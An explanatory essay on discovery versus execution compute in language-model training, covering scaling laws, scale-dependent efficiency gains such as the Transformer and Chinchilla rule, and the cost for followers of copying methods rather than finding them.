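# Discovery compute and execution compute: finding or copying AI efficiency gains that appear only at large scale

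## What discovery compute and execution compute are

Discovery compute is the computation an AI developer spends on finding and testing training methods before it trains the model it will release. Execution compute is the computation it then spends on that final training run. The distinction matters in a dispute about who can build advanced language models. Some training improvements save little computation in small runs but a great deal in large ones. If finding them takes experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, poorer developers cannot afford to find them. They may not need to find them themselves, because some developers publish their methods and release trained models for anyone to download.

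### What a training run costs

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Pre-training is the stage that first sets them. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model estimates the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The loss measures how badly these estimates fit the text. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

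Researchers count the cost in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The count follows almost entirely from the size of the model and the amount of text. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to make its prediction. Working out the corrections takes about 4N more. As *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains, the program has to calculate how the loss depends on the parameters of each layer and also how it depends on that layer's inputs, and each calculation costs as much as the prediction did. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text:

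C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the estimate in this form. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, such as the part of the compute that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, as Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, advises. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 2 trillion tokens. A model of the same total size that used every parameter for every token would take ten times as much. If a developer keeps N or D secret, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying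 the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI puts that fraction at 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules gives 10^23 FLOP as the typical compute for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a policy proposal that puts the largest current training runs at 10^26 FLOP.

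What a developer gets for all this is a lower loss, and the improvement is fairly regular. If the developer divides its compute sensibly between model size and data, the loss L falls with compute C roughly as

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is a floor that the loss cannot go below with any amount of compute, because text is never fully predictable. A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. This is a power law, so the part of the loss above the floor plots as a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted the law without a floor, found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by only about 11 percent. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports approximate power laws for the standard language models it used as a baseline.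 But no theory guarantees that the line stays straight outside the range of the experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, warns that the slope can differ from one regime to another. Much of the dispute is about how far beyond the last data point a developer can trust the line.

### Search, validation and execution

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the expenses that come before a model's final training run: experiments at various sizes, generating synthetic training data, testing which ideas work, and training whole models that the company never releases. At each of the three companies they examined, these together cost more than the final runs.

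Discovery compute has two parts, search and validation. Search means trying candidate methods, most of which the developer drops. Once the developer has picked a method, validation checks that it still works in larger runs and alongside everything else in the design. For example, a developer might compare two small models in an afternoon and find that a new rule for updating the parameters works better. Validating that rule might then take a series of progressively larger runs, with the new data and the new architecture in place, before anyone would use it in a final run.

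A copier can skip most of the search, because a paper describing a working method saves it from trying the alternatives that failed. It can skip some of the validation, because the paper shows that the method worked in a large run with one developer's data, software and settings, but it still has to test the method with its own. It needs the full execution compute if it wants to train its own model. Downloading open weights, the trained parameters of somebody else's model, avoids even that, but competitors can download the same model. Besides copying from papers, Denain and Wu mention rumors, training on text that a leading model has generated, and working backwards from a model's behavior. They add that just knowing something is possible helps a competitor focus its efforts.

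European regulators have drawn a similar line. The EU's AI Act can place extra duties on developers of models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Under the European Commission (2025) guidelines, developers must count computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic data and even of samples they discard. They need not count computation that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into more efficient training techniques. So a developer that used ten times as much compute on such research as on its final run would report the same training compute as one that read about the result and copied it.

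### How a gain can grow with compute

Researchers measure how much compute a new method saves by comparing it with an old one at equal performance. If the old method needs three times as much compute to reach the same loss, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3x. A single number is enough only if the saving is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function, f(C), where a model trained with the new method and compute C/f(C) performs as well as one trained with the old method and compute C. A value below 1 means the new method is worse at that scale. The function can also be undefined at some scales, because a new method that stops improving at some loss can't match an old method that goes lower. The gain also depends on which old method is used for comparison, so the same series of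 models can show a gain that grows with scale over an older design and a constant gain over a more recent one.

The power law shows how f can grow. Suppose that both methods follow one, with the same floor E. That is a reasonable assumption if, as Gundlach and colleagues hold, the floor belongs to the text and not to the model. Let the old method have constant A and exponent α, and the new method constant B and exponent α′. The losses are equal when the parts above the floor are equal:

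A × C^(−α) = B × (C/f)^(−α′)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

The first factor is fixed, and the second depends on the ratio of the exponents. If the new method has the same exponent as the old one, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant, so the method is a scale-invariant innovation. On the logarithmic plot, its line runs parallel to the old one and below it. If the new exponent is larger, the new line is steeper and the gain grows with compute, so the innovation is scale-dependent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also explains the difference using parallel and tilted lines, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a higher exponent implies a multiplier that increases with compute.

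Small differences in the exponent have a large effect on f. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, an older type of network, and 0.093 for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. With those values, f grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A single exponent can't describe every scale-dependent innovation. For example, the gain from changing how a developer divides compute between model size and data can shrink and then grow again as runs get larger.

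An invented example shows what the formula means for a laboratory. Let the gain of some new method be

f(C) = 0.5 × (C/10^18)^0.2

which is what would follow if, say, the old exponent were 0.08 and the new one 0.10.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Gain f(C) | Compute with the new method for the same loss (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.5x | 2 × 10^18 |
| 3.2 × 10^19 | 1x | 3.2 × 10^19 |
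| 10^20 | 1.3x | 8 × 10^19 |
| 10^23 | 5x | 2 × 10^22 |
| 10^25 | 12.6x | 8 × 10^23 |

At 10^18 FLOP, the method performs only as well as the old method would with half the compute. It breaks even a little above 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and at 10^25 FLOP it matches the old method with more than twelve times the compute. A laboratory that tests ideas only at 10^18 FLOP rejects the method, which is the right decision given its evidence.

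To find gains that appear only at large scale, a laboratory has to test many candidates in larger runs, including those that fail, because it does not know in advance which will work. Testing a hundred candidates with one run each at 10^18 FLOP uses 10^20 FLOP in total, a hundred-thousandth of a final run of 10^25. Testing them at 10^23 FLOP each uses as much compute as the final run itself. Scale-dependence can therefore increase the compute needed for search as well as for validation.

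### What "needs scale" can mean

People on both sides of the dispute say that certain methods need scale, and the phrase covers at least three different claims.

Saying that a gain appears only at large scale can mean that the gain is small or negative below a certain size. This is a property of the method itself, so more careful measurement doesn't change it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a Transformer needs. It seemed to offer little when researchers first tested it, mainly on small models that were not short of memory, but it became valuable in larger models. A developer that copies such a method still needs enough compute to benefit from it. In the invented example, a follower that can use only 10^20 FLOP gets a 1.3x gain from the published method, while a rival with 10^25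 FLOP gets 12.6x.

It can also mean that nobody can detect the gain in a small run, which is a claim about experiments. With the exponents above, the new method's loss above the floor is only about 2 percent lower than the old method's at 10^20 FLOP, but about 22 percent lower at 10^25. The effects of ordinary tuning can easily hide a 2 percent difference. Gundlach and colleagues mention that researchers long thought SGD, a standard rule for updating parameters, was inherently worse than Adam, another such rule, for training Transformers, until a later study found a very small difference with the right settings. Forethought argues that when a gain grows with scale, even a rough version of a new method can beat a well-tuned old one in a large run.

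A gain too small to be useful may still be large enough to measure, so the two claims need separating. In the invented example, runs at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP would show gains of 0.5x, 0.8x and 1.3x. A laboratory could extrapolate from these to the 5x gain at 10^23 FLOP without any run above 10^20. Josephson reports an objection of this kind from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that small experiments might be enough if researchers extrapolate from them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls innovations like the one in the example "compute-dependent", a label that refers to the scale at which a method's main benefits appear and researchers can confirm them. Sanderson and colleagues accept that someone may well have first identified the method in a small experiment, and they do not think that a single threshold separates small from large.

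The last claim is that some faults appear only at large scale. A method can do well in every small test and then go wrong in a large run, because training becomes unstable or the advantage fades. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Such faults mean that validating any method takes a lot of compute, even if its gain is constant, since a developer about to commit to a very large run wants evidence from a run of nearly that size. They also make a published large run unusually valuable to a copier, because another developer has already taken the risk and shown that the method works.

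Josephson argues that discovery compute matters because the largest gains have historically come from methods that took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. On this view, developers without that compute will find such methods more slowly, and restrictions on their hardware will hold them back. Denain and Wu raise the opposing possibility that, if most of the spending goes on exploration, a competitor that learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. The competitor would need enough compute for its final training run and some checks of its own, but could leave most of the search to others.

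## The case that finding scale-dependent gains takes near-frontier experiments

Proponents of the view that finding scale-dependent gains takes near-frontier experiments point to the history of language modeling. They argue that the largest efficiency gains came from scale-dependent innovations, and that a laboratory limited to small tests has little reason to pick these out from dozens of other candidates that look equally modest. On this view, compute-rich developers are more likely to find such a method, and they also have the large runs in which it saves the most compute.

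Josephson takes the strongest position, estimating that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative efficiency gain so far and calling the rest "small peanuts." He therefore considers access to large-scale compute a significant research advantage, because it lets an organization test algorithms that look unpromising or harmful in small models.

### Where the gains from 2012 to 2023 came from

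The most detailed measurements come from Gundlach and colleagues. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues set out to find which algorithms were responsible. They began with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

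Most of the components made little difference. Rotary encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, gave 1.44x over the scheme in the original Transformer. A newer function inside each layer gave 1.17x, and changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, made a difference of less than 5 percent. The gains also overlapped. The separate results for four of the changes multiply to 3.55x, but the four together gave only 1.33x.

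The team then trained models of increasing size, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to compare Transformers with LSTMs. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3, which it reached with around 10^15 FLOP, and 29x at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach.

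Gundlach and colleagues extend the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they use for 2023, and get the gains below. Because the gains multiply, the last column lists each one's share of the sum of their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data ("Chinchilla") | 3.7x | 16% |
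| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. At 10^15 FLOP, the decade's progress comes to only about 76x, even after the team adds estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens. Developers with large budgets therefore gained far more from the same published algorithms than developers with small ones.

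Gundlach and colleagues write that scale-dependent innovations "may appear modest at small scales", and conclude that researchers will struggle to recognize a transformative one before they have committed substantial compute. Limits on compute would then hinder finding these gains as well as using them. They also raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse but would make large ones better, like the invented example above.

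The size of these gains is much less certain than their direction. The experiments reached roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures lie five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25 percent narrower and 25 percent wider. It ranges from 485x to 35,860x if the curves are fixed to match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17x to more than two million if they aren't. They also acknowledge that more thorough tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. Nobody is likely to check the result directly, because an LSTM would need almost 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match the Transformer at the 2023 budget.

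Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the total gain has changed between versions of their paper. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gave 6,930x, about twice the current figure. Forethought cites 21,400x from an older version, for a period that runs to 2025. These totals are within about an order of magnitude of the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. The share that Gundlach and colleagues assign to scale-dependent changes has been steadier, at close to 90 percent in both the conference abstract and the current version.

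Even if the extrapolation is right, it mostly concerns how much a method saves in a large run, not whether anyone could have found the method in a small one. The LSTM comparison counts against the claim that finding such methods takes near-frontier experiments. The gain was already 7.9x at 10^15 FLOP, several times larger than any other single gain the team measured, and both the gain and the steeper slope showed up in models that a university group can train. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2017, with about 12 hours for each full series of model sizes. At that rate, running such a series for a hundred candidate architectures would take 50 days on the same machine.

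That figure makes small experiments look somewhat better than they are. Gundlach and colleagues compared two architectures that researchers had already spent years learning to train, and they note that finding good settings for the Transformer took many years. A new architecture hasn't had that work done, so weak results in its first scaling series may be due more to poorly chosen settings than to the architecture itself.

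The historical sample is also very small. Two changes account for nearly all the scale-dependent gain, and one architecture accounts for most of that. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in slope for the remaining innovations, which suggests that researchers can find most ordinary improvements with little compute. But even the small gap between the fitted exponents, 0.089 for a Transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 for a modern one, would double the modern version's advantage between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP if the gap is real. Forethought also cites later studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2x.

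### Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent change is a better example of a gain that is hard to see in small runs. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text, because the compute needed is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted a rule for this choice to experiments that were small by later standards. As Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct it, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best number of tokens grows only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following the rule would make its model more than five times larger and slightly less than double the text.

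In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a different rule, which became known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. They described the loss as

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second term is the penalty for having too small a model, and the third is the penalty for having too little text. The best split of a budget is the one at which moving compute from one to the other no longer lowers the sum. With these constants, the best N grows as C^0.45 and the best D as C^0.55, so model and data should grow at fairly similar rates. Kaplan's rule puts nearly all the extra compute into reducing the second term, and in large runs the third term comes to dominate the loss.

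The formulas Gundlach and colleagues use let us compare the two rules at any compute budget. The last column gives the compute-equivalent gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule.

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 9 million parameters, 1.8 billion tokens | 28 million parameters, 0.6 billion tokens | 1.5x |
| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0x |
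| 10^21 | 8 billion parameters, 21 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8x |
| 10^23 | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7.3x |

(Hoffmann and colleagues also recommended a simpler ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. At 10^23 FLOP that gives a larger model than the formula does, but still one far smaller than Kaplan's.)

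Around 10^19 FLOP the two rules recommend almost the same model, so a developer working at that size would have lost little by following the wrong one. The wrong rule's error was in its slope, so the loss grew as developers applied it to budgets further from the experiments behind it. The gains from using the correct rule were calculated by assuming that Hoffmann's formula is exactly true, and nobody measured them by training pairs of large models.

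*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, offers two guesses about why the correction took two years. One is that the error made little difference until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. Developers with small budgets would then have had no reason to look for it. The other is that exposing the error took an expensive sweep of large training runs, which those developers could not have afforded. Both guesses fit the case for near-frontier experiments.

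The episode best supports the need for large-scale validation. Researchers had fitted a smooth line to small runs, and it looked reliable but was misleading a few orders of magnitude further out. That is a reason to check any extrapolation at larger sizes before relying on it, including the one from 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP on which the 3,360x figure depends.

### The University of Chicago study

Josephson's 99 percent draws on a study by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). In *LLM-e Guess*, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent classes, which roughly match scale-dependent and scale-invariant innovations. The same five researchers later revised the paper as *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They left out methods whose main benefit is to make larger runs possible, such as software for spreading a run over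 many chips.

The team took the gains for the most important methods from published papers. They estimate 20x to 50x for the Transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some earlier tokens. They class all three as compute-dependent. They estimate about 1.7x each for rotary encoding and layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and class both as compute-independent. Josephson does not show how he reached 99 percent. Multiplying the study's estimates within each class and comparing logarithms, as in the first table above, gives a compute-dependent share of 86 to 89 percent.

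These estimates can't show that a gain grows with scale, because most of them come from a single comparison at a single size. The clearest example is the figure for the Transformer, the largest in the study, which comes from translation models of 2017. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, less than a ten-thousandth of a 10^23 FLOP run, and the best older model took 7.7 × 10^19. The estimates are also rough. The study's 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts models is several times the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues allow for the same technique.

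XLab ran some experiments on scaled-down versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. Josephson describes one model with about 165 million parameters and a combined gain of about 3.5x from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on a graphics chip. The revised paper instead describes two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and the 3.5x gain applies only to the smaller one.

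| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Last three combined | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

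Foley and colleagues take this as support for their classification, because the compute-dependent methods harm the smaller model and have almost no effect on the larger one. But the compute-independent gains also change with scale. Their combined gain falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size, and if that continued, little of it would be left in a large model.

The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both multi-query and sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, and sparse attention's was much lower, at 3.418 against 3.542. By the study's definition, a method that beats the baseline's final loss in the same number of steps has a gain above 1, so either the losses or the gains must be wrong. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to clearly helpful between the two sizes. That would be better evidence for compute-dependence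 than the published gains, and a model of 110 million parameters would have been enough to find it.

The study's main example of a benefit that did not show up in small tests is multi-query attention, the memory-saving technique that Josephson cites. When a Transformer generates text, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and each of its parallel attention units, or heads, keeps its own set. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set, so a model with 32 heads stores 1/32 as many keys and values.

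Josephson also posted his article on LessWrong, an online forum, where a reader pointed out that loss is the wrong test for a method like this. Multi-query attention is meant to make a trained model cheaper to run, which the experiments did not measure. The reader added that anyone can calculate the saving for a large model from its dimensions, without training one. The revised paper by Foley and colleagues weakens the example further. It reports that the 2019 paper introducing the method had already found a twelvefold speedup in generating text, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token, with almost no change in translation quality. The benefit was visible in a small model from the start, though it may not have mattered much until models became large and expensive to run.

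The same reader objected that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP, but conceded that famous examples may be misleading. The largest single advances are probably the easiest to notice, so researchers would likely find them early and in small runs. The effects of the methods that leading companies now keep secret may be much harder to predict from one scale to another.

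### Pools of methods that open as compute grows

Forethought suggests a reason why large experiments might keep turning up new methods. If all improvements are scale-invariant, researchers draw them from one fixed pool, and more compute lets them run more experiments but doesn't make any particular method easier to spot. If most improvements are scale-dependent, there are many pools, each belonging to a certain range of compute. Researchers can start exploring a pool when the largest runs reach the size at which its methods begin to matter, and they explore it more thoroughly as more of them become able to do runs of that size.

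In the second world, the developers with the largest runs are the first to enter each new pool, before anyone else has picked out the best methods. Forethought suggests that their extra compute can also partly substitute for research taste, meaning good judgment about which ideas are worth trying, because a good method's advantage is more obvious in a larger run. It imagines a present in which nobody has discovered the Transformer. A badly built first attempt might be only 100 times better than an LSTM, when a good one would be 1,000 times better, but researchers would still notice it.

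This also implies that a leader's advantage in any one pool of methods is temporary. Others can explore the pool once they have enough compute to run experiments of the right size, and by then its methods may give larger gains than when the leader could first explore it. Forethought imagines a method that gives a 3x gain today and would give 100x if someone found it later and used it with more compute.

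Forethought's account is a model of how discovery might work, and it doesn't estimate how many methods a pool holds or where new pools begin. The historical evidence for it is mostly the same two changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. The Transformer fits the model poorly, because it is the most valuable method on record and yet came from one of the pools that need the least compute to search. The fitted curves for Transformers and LSTMs, extended downward, cross somewhere around 10^13 FLOP, which is less than one modern AI chip can do in a second. Extrapolating to such small runs is no more reliable than extrapolating to large ones, but the measured 7.9x gain at 10^15 FLOP also shows that the Transformer's advantage appears in small runs. The Chinchilla correction fits much better, since it gave almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP and a large one at 10^23.

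### How large the experiments would have to be

Josephson thinks mid-scale experiments, smaller than a final training run, probably give enough evidence to pick out promising compute-dependent methods, with researchers' judgment and some theory as a guide. In answer to Davidson's point about extrapolation, he says leading laboratories now mean something different by "small". A mid-scale test on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips is small next to the training of GPT-4, but few independent researchers could pay for it.

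Two hundred H100s running for a week at 40 percent of peak speed perform roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 1/2,000 of a final run of 10^26 FLOP, so "near-frontier" overstates the scale that Josephson's argument requires. But it is still almost four times the compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. Testing a hundred methods at this size would take about 5 percent of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP final run, which a leading developer could easily set aside. For a follower whose final run is 10^25 FLOP, the same tests would take half as much compute as the run itself.

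Even the richest laboratories begin with small tests. Foley and colleagues quote a 2025 podcast in which Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that the company's researchers try many ideas at small scale, take the ones that work to medium scale, then run larger experiments, and finally add the survivors to the recipe for the next model. A method that harms small models would usually fail at the first stage, even at Google, unless someone had a reason to expect its results to improve with size. Google's extra compute helps most with methods that already show some promise in small models, because Google can try more of them and test more of them at larger sizes.

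## The case that followers can copy instead of discover

Even if Josephson is right about how much compute discovery takes, followers might still do well, because only the first developer to find a method has to spend that compute. A training method is a set of instructions, so one developer's use of it doesn't stop others from using it, and a method that took 10^25 FLOP to find is no harder to write down than one that took 10^18. Once a leader has learned that a method works in large runs, other developers only have to run it.

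The argument is especially strong for scale-dependent methods. A follower that tests the invented method from the first section at 10^18 FLOP will get a disappointing result. But if it has read a leader's report of a 12.6x gain at 10^25 FLOP, it has good reason to ignore its own test, because the report provides the large-scale result that the follower lacked the compute to produce.

### The copier's share of the cost

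If the copier trains a model of the same size as the original, its cost relative to the discoverer's is

(residual validation + execution) / (search + validation + execution)

Residual validation means the checks the copier still has to run with its own data and software. The ratio can't fall below the share of the discoverer's spending that went on execution. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final training runs of released models. A copier that skipped everything else would pay 10 percent of the original cost. This is a minimum, because OpenAI's other spending included generating synthetic data, which a copier might have to do for itself. If the copier's own data and checks cost another $1 billion, the ratio would be 30 percent.

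The ratio also poses a problem for people who think that discovery takes near-frontier experiments, because the more compute discovery takes, the more a follower saves by copying. Suppose that a leader uses 10^25 FLOP for its final run and 5 × 10^24 for validation, and that a copier does the same final run but needs only 10^24 for validation. If the leader found the method by testing a hundred candidates at 10^18 FLOP each, the search adds almost nothing to its total, and the copier uses 73 percent as much compute as the leader. If the leader had to test them at 10^23 FLOP each, the copier uses 44 percent as much.

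### What there is to copy

How much the copier saves depends on what it has to work from.

| What the follower has | Search left to do | Validation left to do | Execution left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that something is possible | Much of it, in a narrower range | All | All |
| A published method | Little, for that method | Tests with its own data, software and design | All |
| A complete recipe | Almost none | A check that the recipe works on its own machines | All |
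| Open weights | None | None | None for that model, all for a new one |

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect of knowing that something is possible to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first one did. Its AI example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture but not its details, loss function or training techniques, which DeepMind published only on the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, averaging about 80 percent on a standard test against 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half as much as training AlphaFold 2.

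So an outline and proof of success replaced a lot of searching. But the final run was small enough for a university group to afford, and the same hints would not have helped a team that needed 10^25 FLOP to use them.

The expense of the final training run limited who could copy GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) studied nine models like GPT-3, each trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. It found that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities and the release of open-source tools sped up other developers, while access to compute was a significant barrier. *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) adds that cheaper chips and published information had cut the cost of replication considerably in two years, but that only well-funded companies and collaborations had managed it.

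In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another post in Cottier's series, reports that until then most developers with direct access to a model of this kind had got it through their own incremental research. After that, they usually got access because one group replicated a model and published it. A single replicator can therefore save everyone else the execution compute as well as the discovery compute, if they are willing to use the model it trained.

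In May 2023 Liang Wenfeng, who had just set up the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek as an offshoot of his investment fund, High-Flyer, contrasted replication with research. Yu Lili (于丽丽) interviewed him in *The Madness of High-Flyer* for Waves, a publication of the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Liang said a company that only wanted to replicate could work from public papers or open-source code and train a model "in a few tries", or just fine-tune an existing one, at very low cost. Research was more expensive because it needed "all kinds of experiments and comparisons", more computing power and better staff. Since language models were all based on published papers and code, he expected both large companies and startups to have their own within about a year.

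Liang was describing a plan, and he gave no figures for either activity. His idea of low cost should also be read against High-Flyer's resources. Yu reports that the firm had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and that no more than five companies in China were thought to have more than 10,000 GPUs. Liang also did not intend to stop at replication. He said that DeepSeek would study the open questions about GPT-4 while replicating it, and that researchers who have done small experiments always want to do larger ones.

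### What imitation costs in other industries

Economists have found that copying in older industries costs more than the argument so far would suggest. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. They defined imitation cost as everything a legal imitator spends up to the product's introduction, including applied research, prototypes, factories and the start of marketing. An imitator had already appeared for 34 of the products, and the team relied on the innovating company's estimates for the other 14.

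In a later survey, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reports that imitation on average cost about 65 percent as much as innovation and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half the products, the cost ratio was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent, and for about one in seven, the imitator spent at least as much as the innovator. In many of those cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator know-how that its patents did not disclose and that rivals could not easily get. Patents themselves made less difference, raising the cost of imitating a patented product by a median of 11 percent.

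These ratios have the same form as the copier's ratio above, since factories and start-up costs roughly correspond to execution for a language model. But the proportions may be very different, because a large part of the 65 percent may have gone on plant, such as a chemical factory, that innovator and imitator each had to build. If execution is only 10 percent of a language-model developer's costs, a copier would have to repeat about 60 percent of the discovery spending to reach Mansfield's average. The finding about know-how is more useful here. A paper on a training method may leave out the settings that failed, the faults in the data and the point at which the run nearly broke down, and the copier has to fill those gaps through residual validation.

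Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explain why copying would cost some firms more than others. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argue that it depends mainly on what the firm already knows, so research both produces new methods and makes the firm better at using other people's. A firm can't simply hire people with this ability, because new staff take time to learn its particular systems and needs. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may be locked out, because it no longer recognizes when a new method matters and catching up becomes more expensive each year.

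On this account, how much validation a follower still has to do depends on its own research experience. A laboratory that has run many training experiments will know which results in a paper to trust and why its first attempt at the method failed, while one that has only ever copied may have to repeat much of the original work. Their earlier article, *Innovation and Learning* (1989), concludes that firms can end up doing more research of their own when there is more to learn from competitors, because they need that research to learn.

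This suggests that a follower needs to do some research, but it is weaker support for running near-frontier experiments. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is complex and poorly suited to its needs, and hardly at all when anyone can use that knowledge without special expertise. A training method released with working code is closer to the second case than one known only from rumor. Much of the expertise also belongs to people, who could gain it from experiments far smaller than a leader's final run.

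### What a copied method is worth to a smaller developer

A follower that copies a scale-dependent method gets only the gain available at its own level of compute, even if copying takes no effort. In the invented example, that gain is 5x at 10^23 FLOP and 12.6x at 10^25 FLOP.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as a function of the compute devoted to it, p = f(b), and suppose that better algorithms raise the whole curve over time. A given level of performance then takes less compute to reach, which they call the access effect, and a given amount of compute produces better performance, which they call the performance effect.

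Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with large, moderate and very small budgets. They assume that everyone has equal access to improvements, so all three use the same algorithms throughout. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first, followed by the second and then the third. By then the first has moved on to something else. The leader stays ahead even though Pilz and colleagues grant the copying argument in full, with no delay and no validation left for followers to do.

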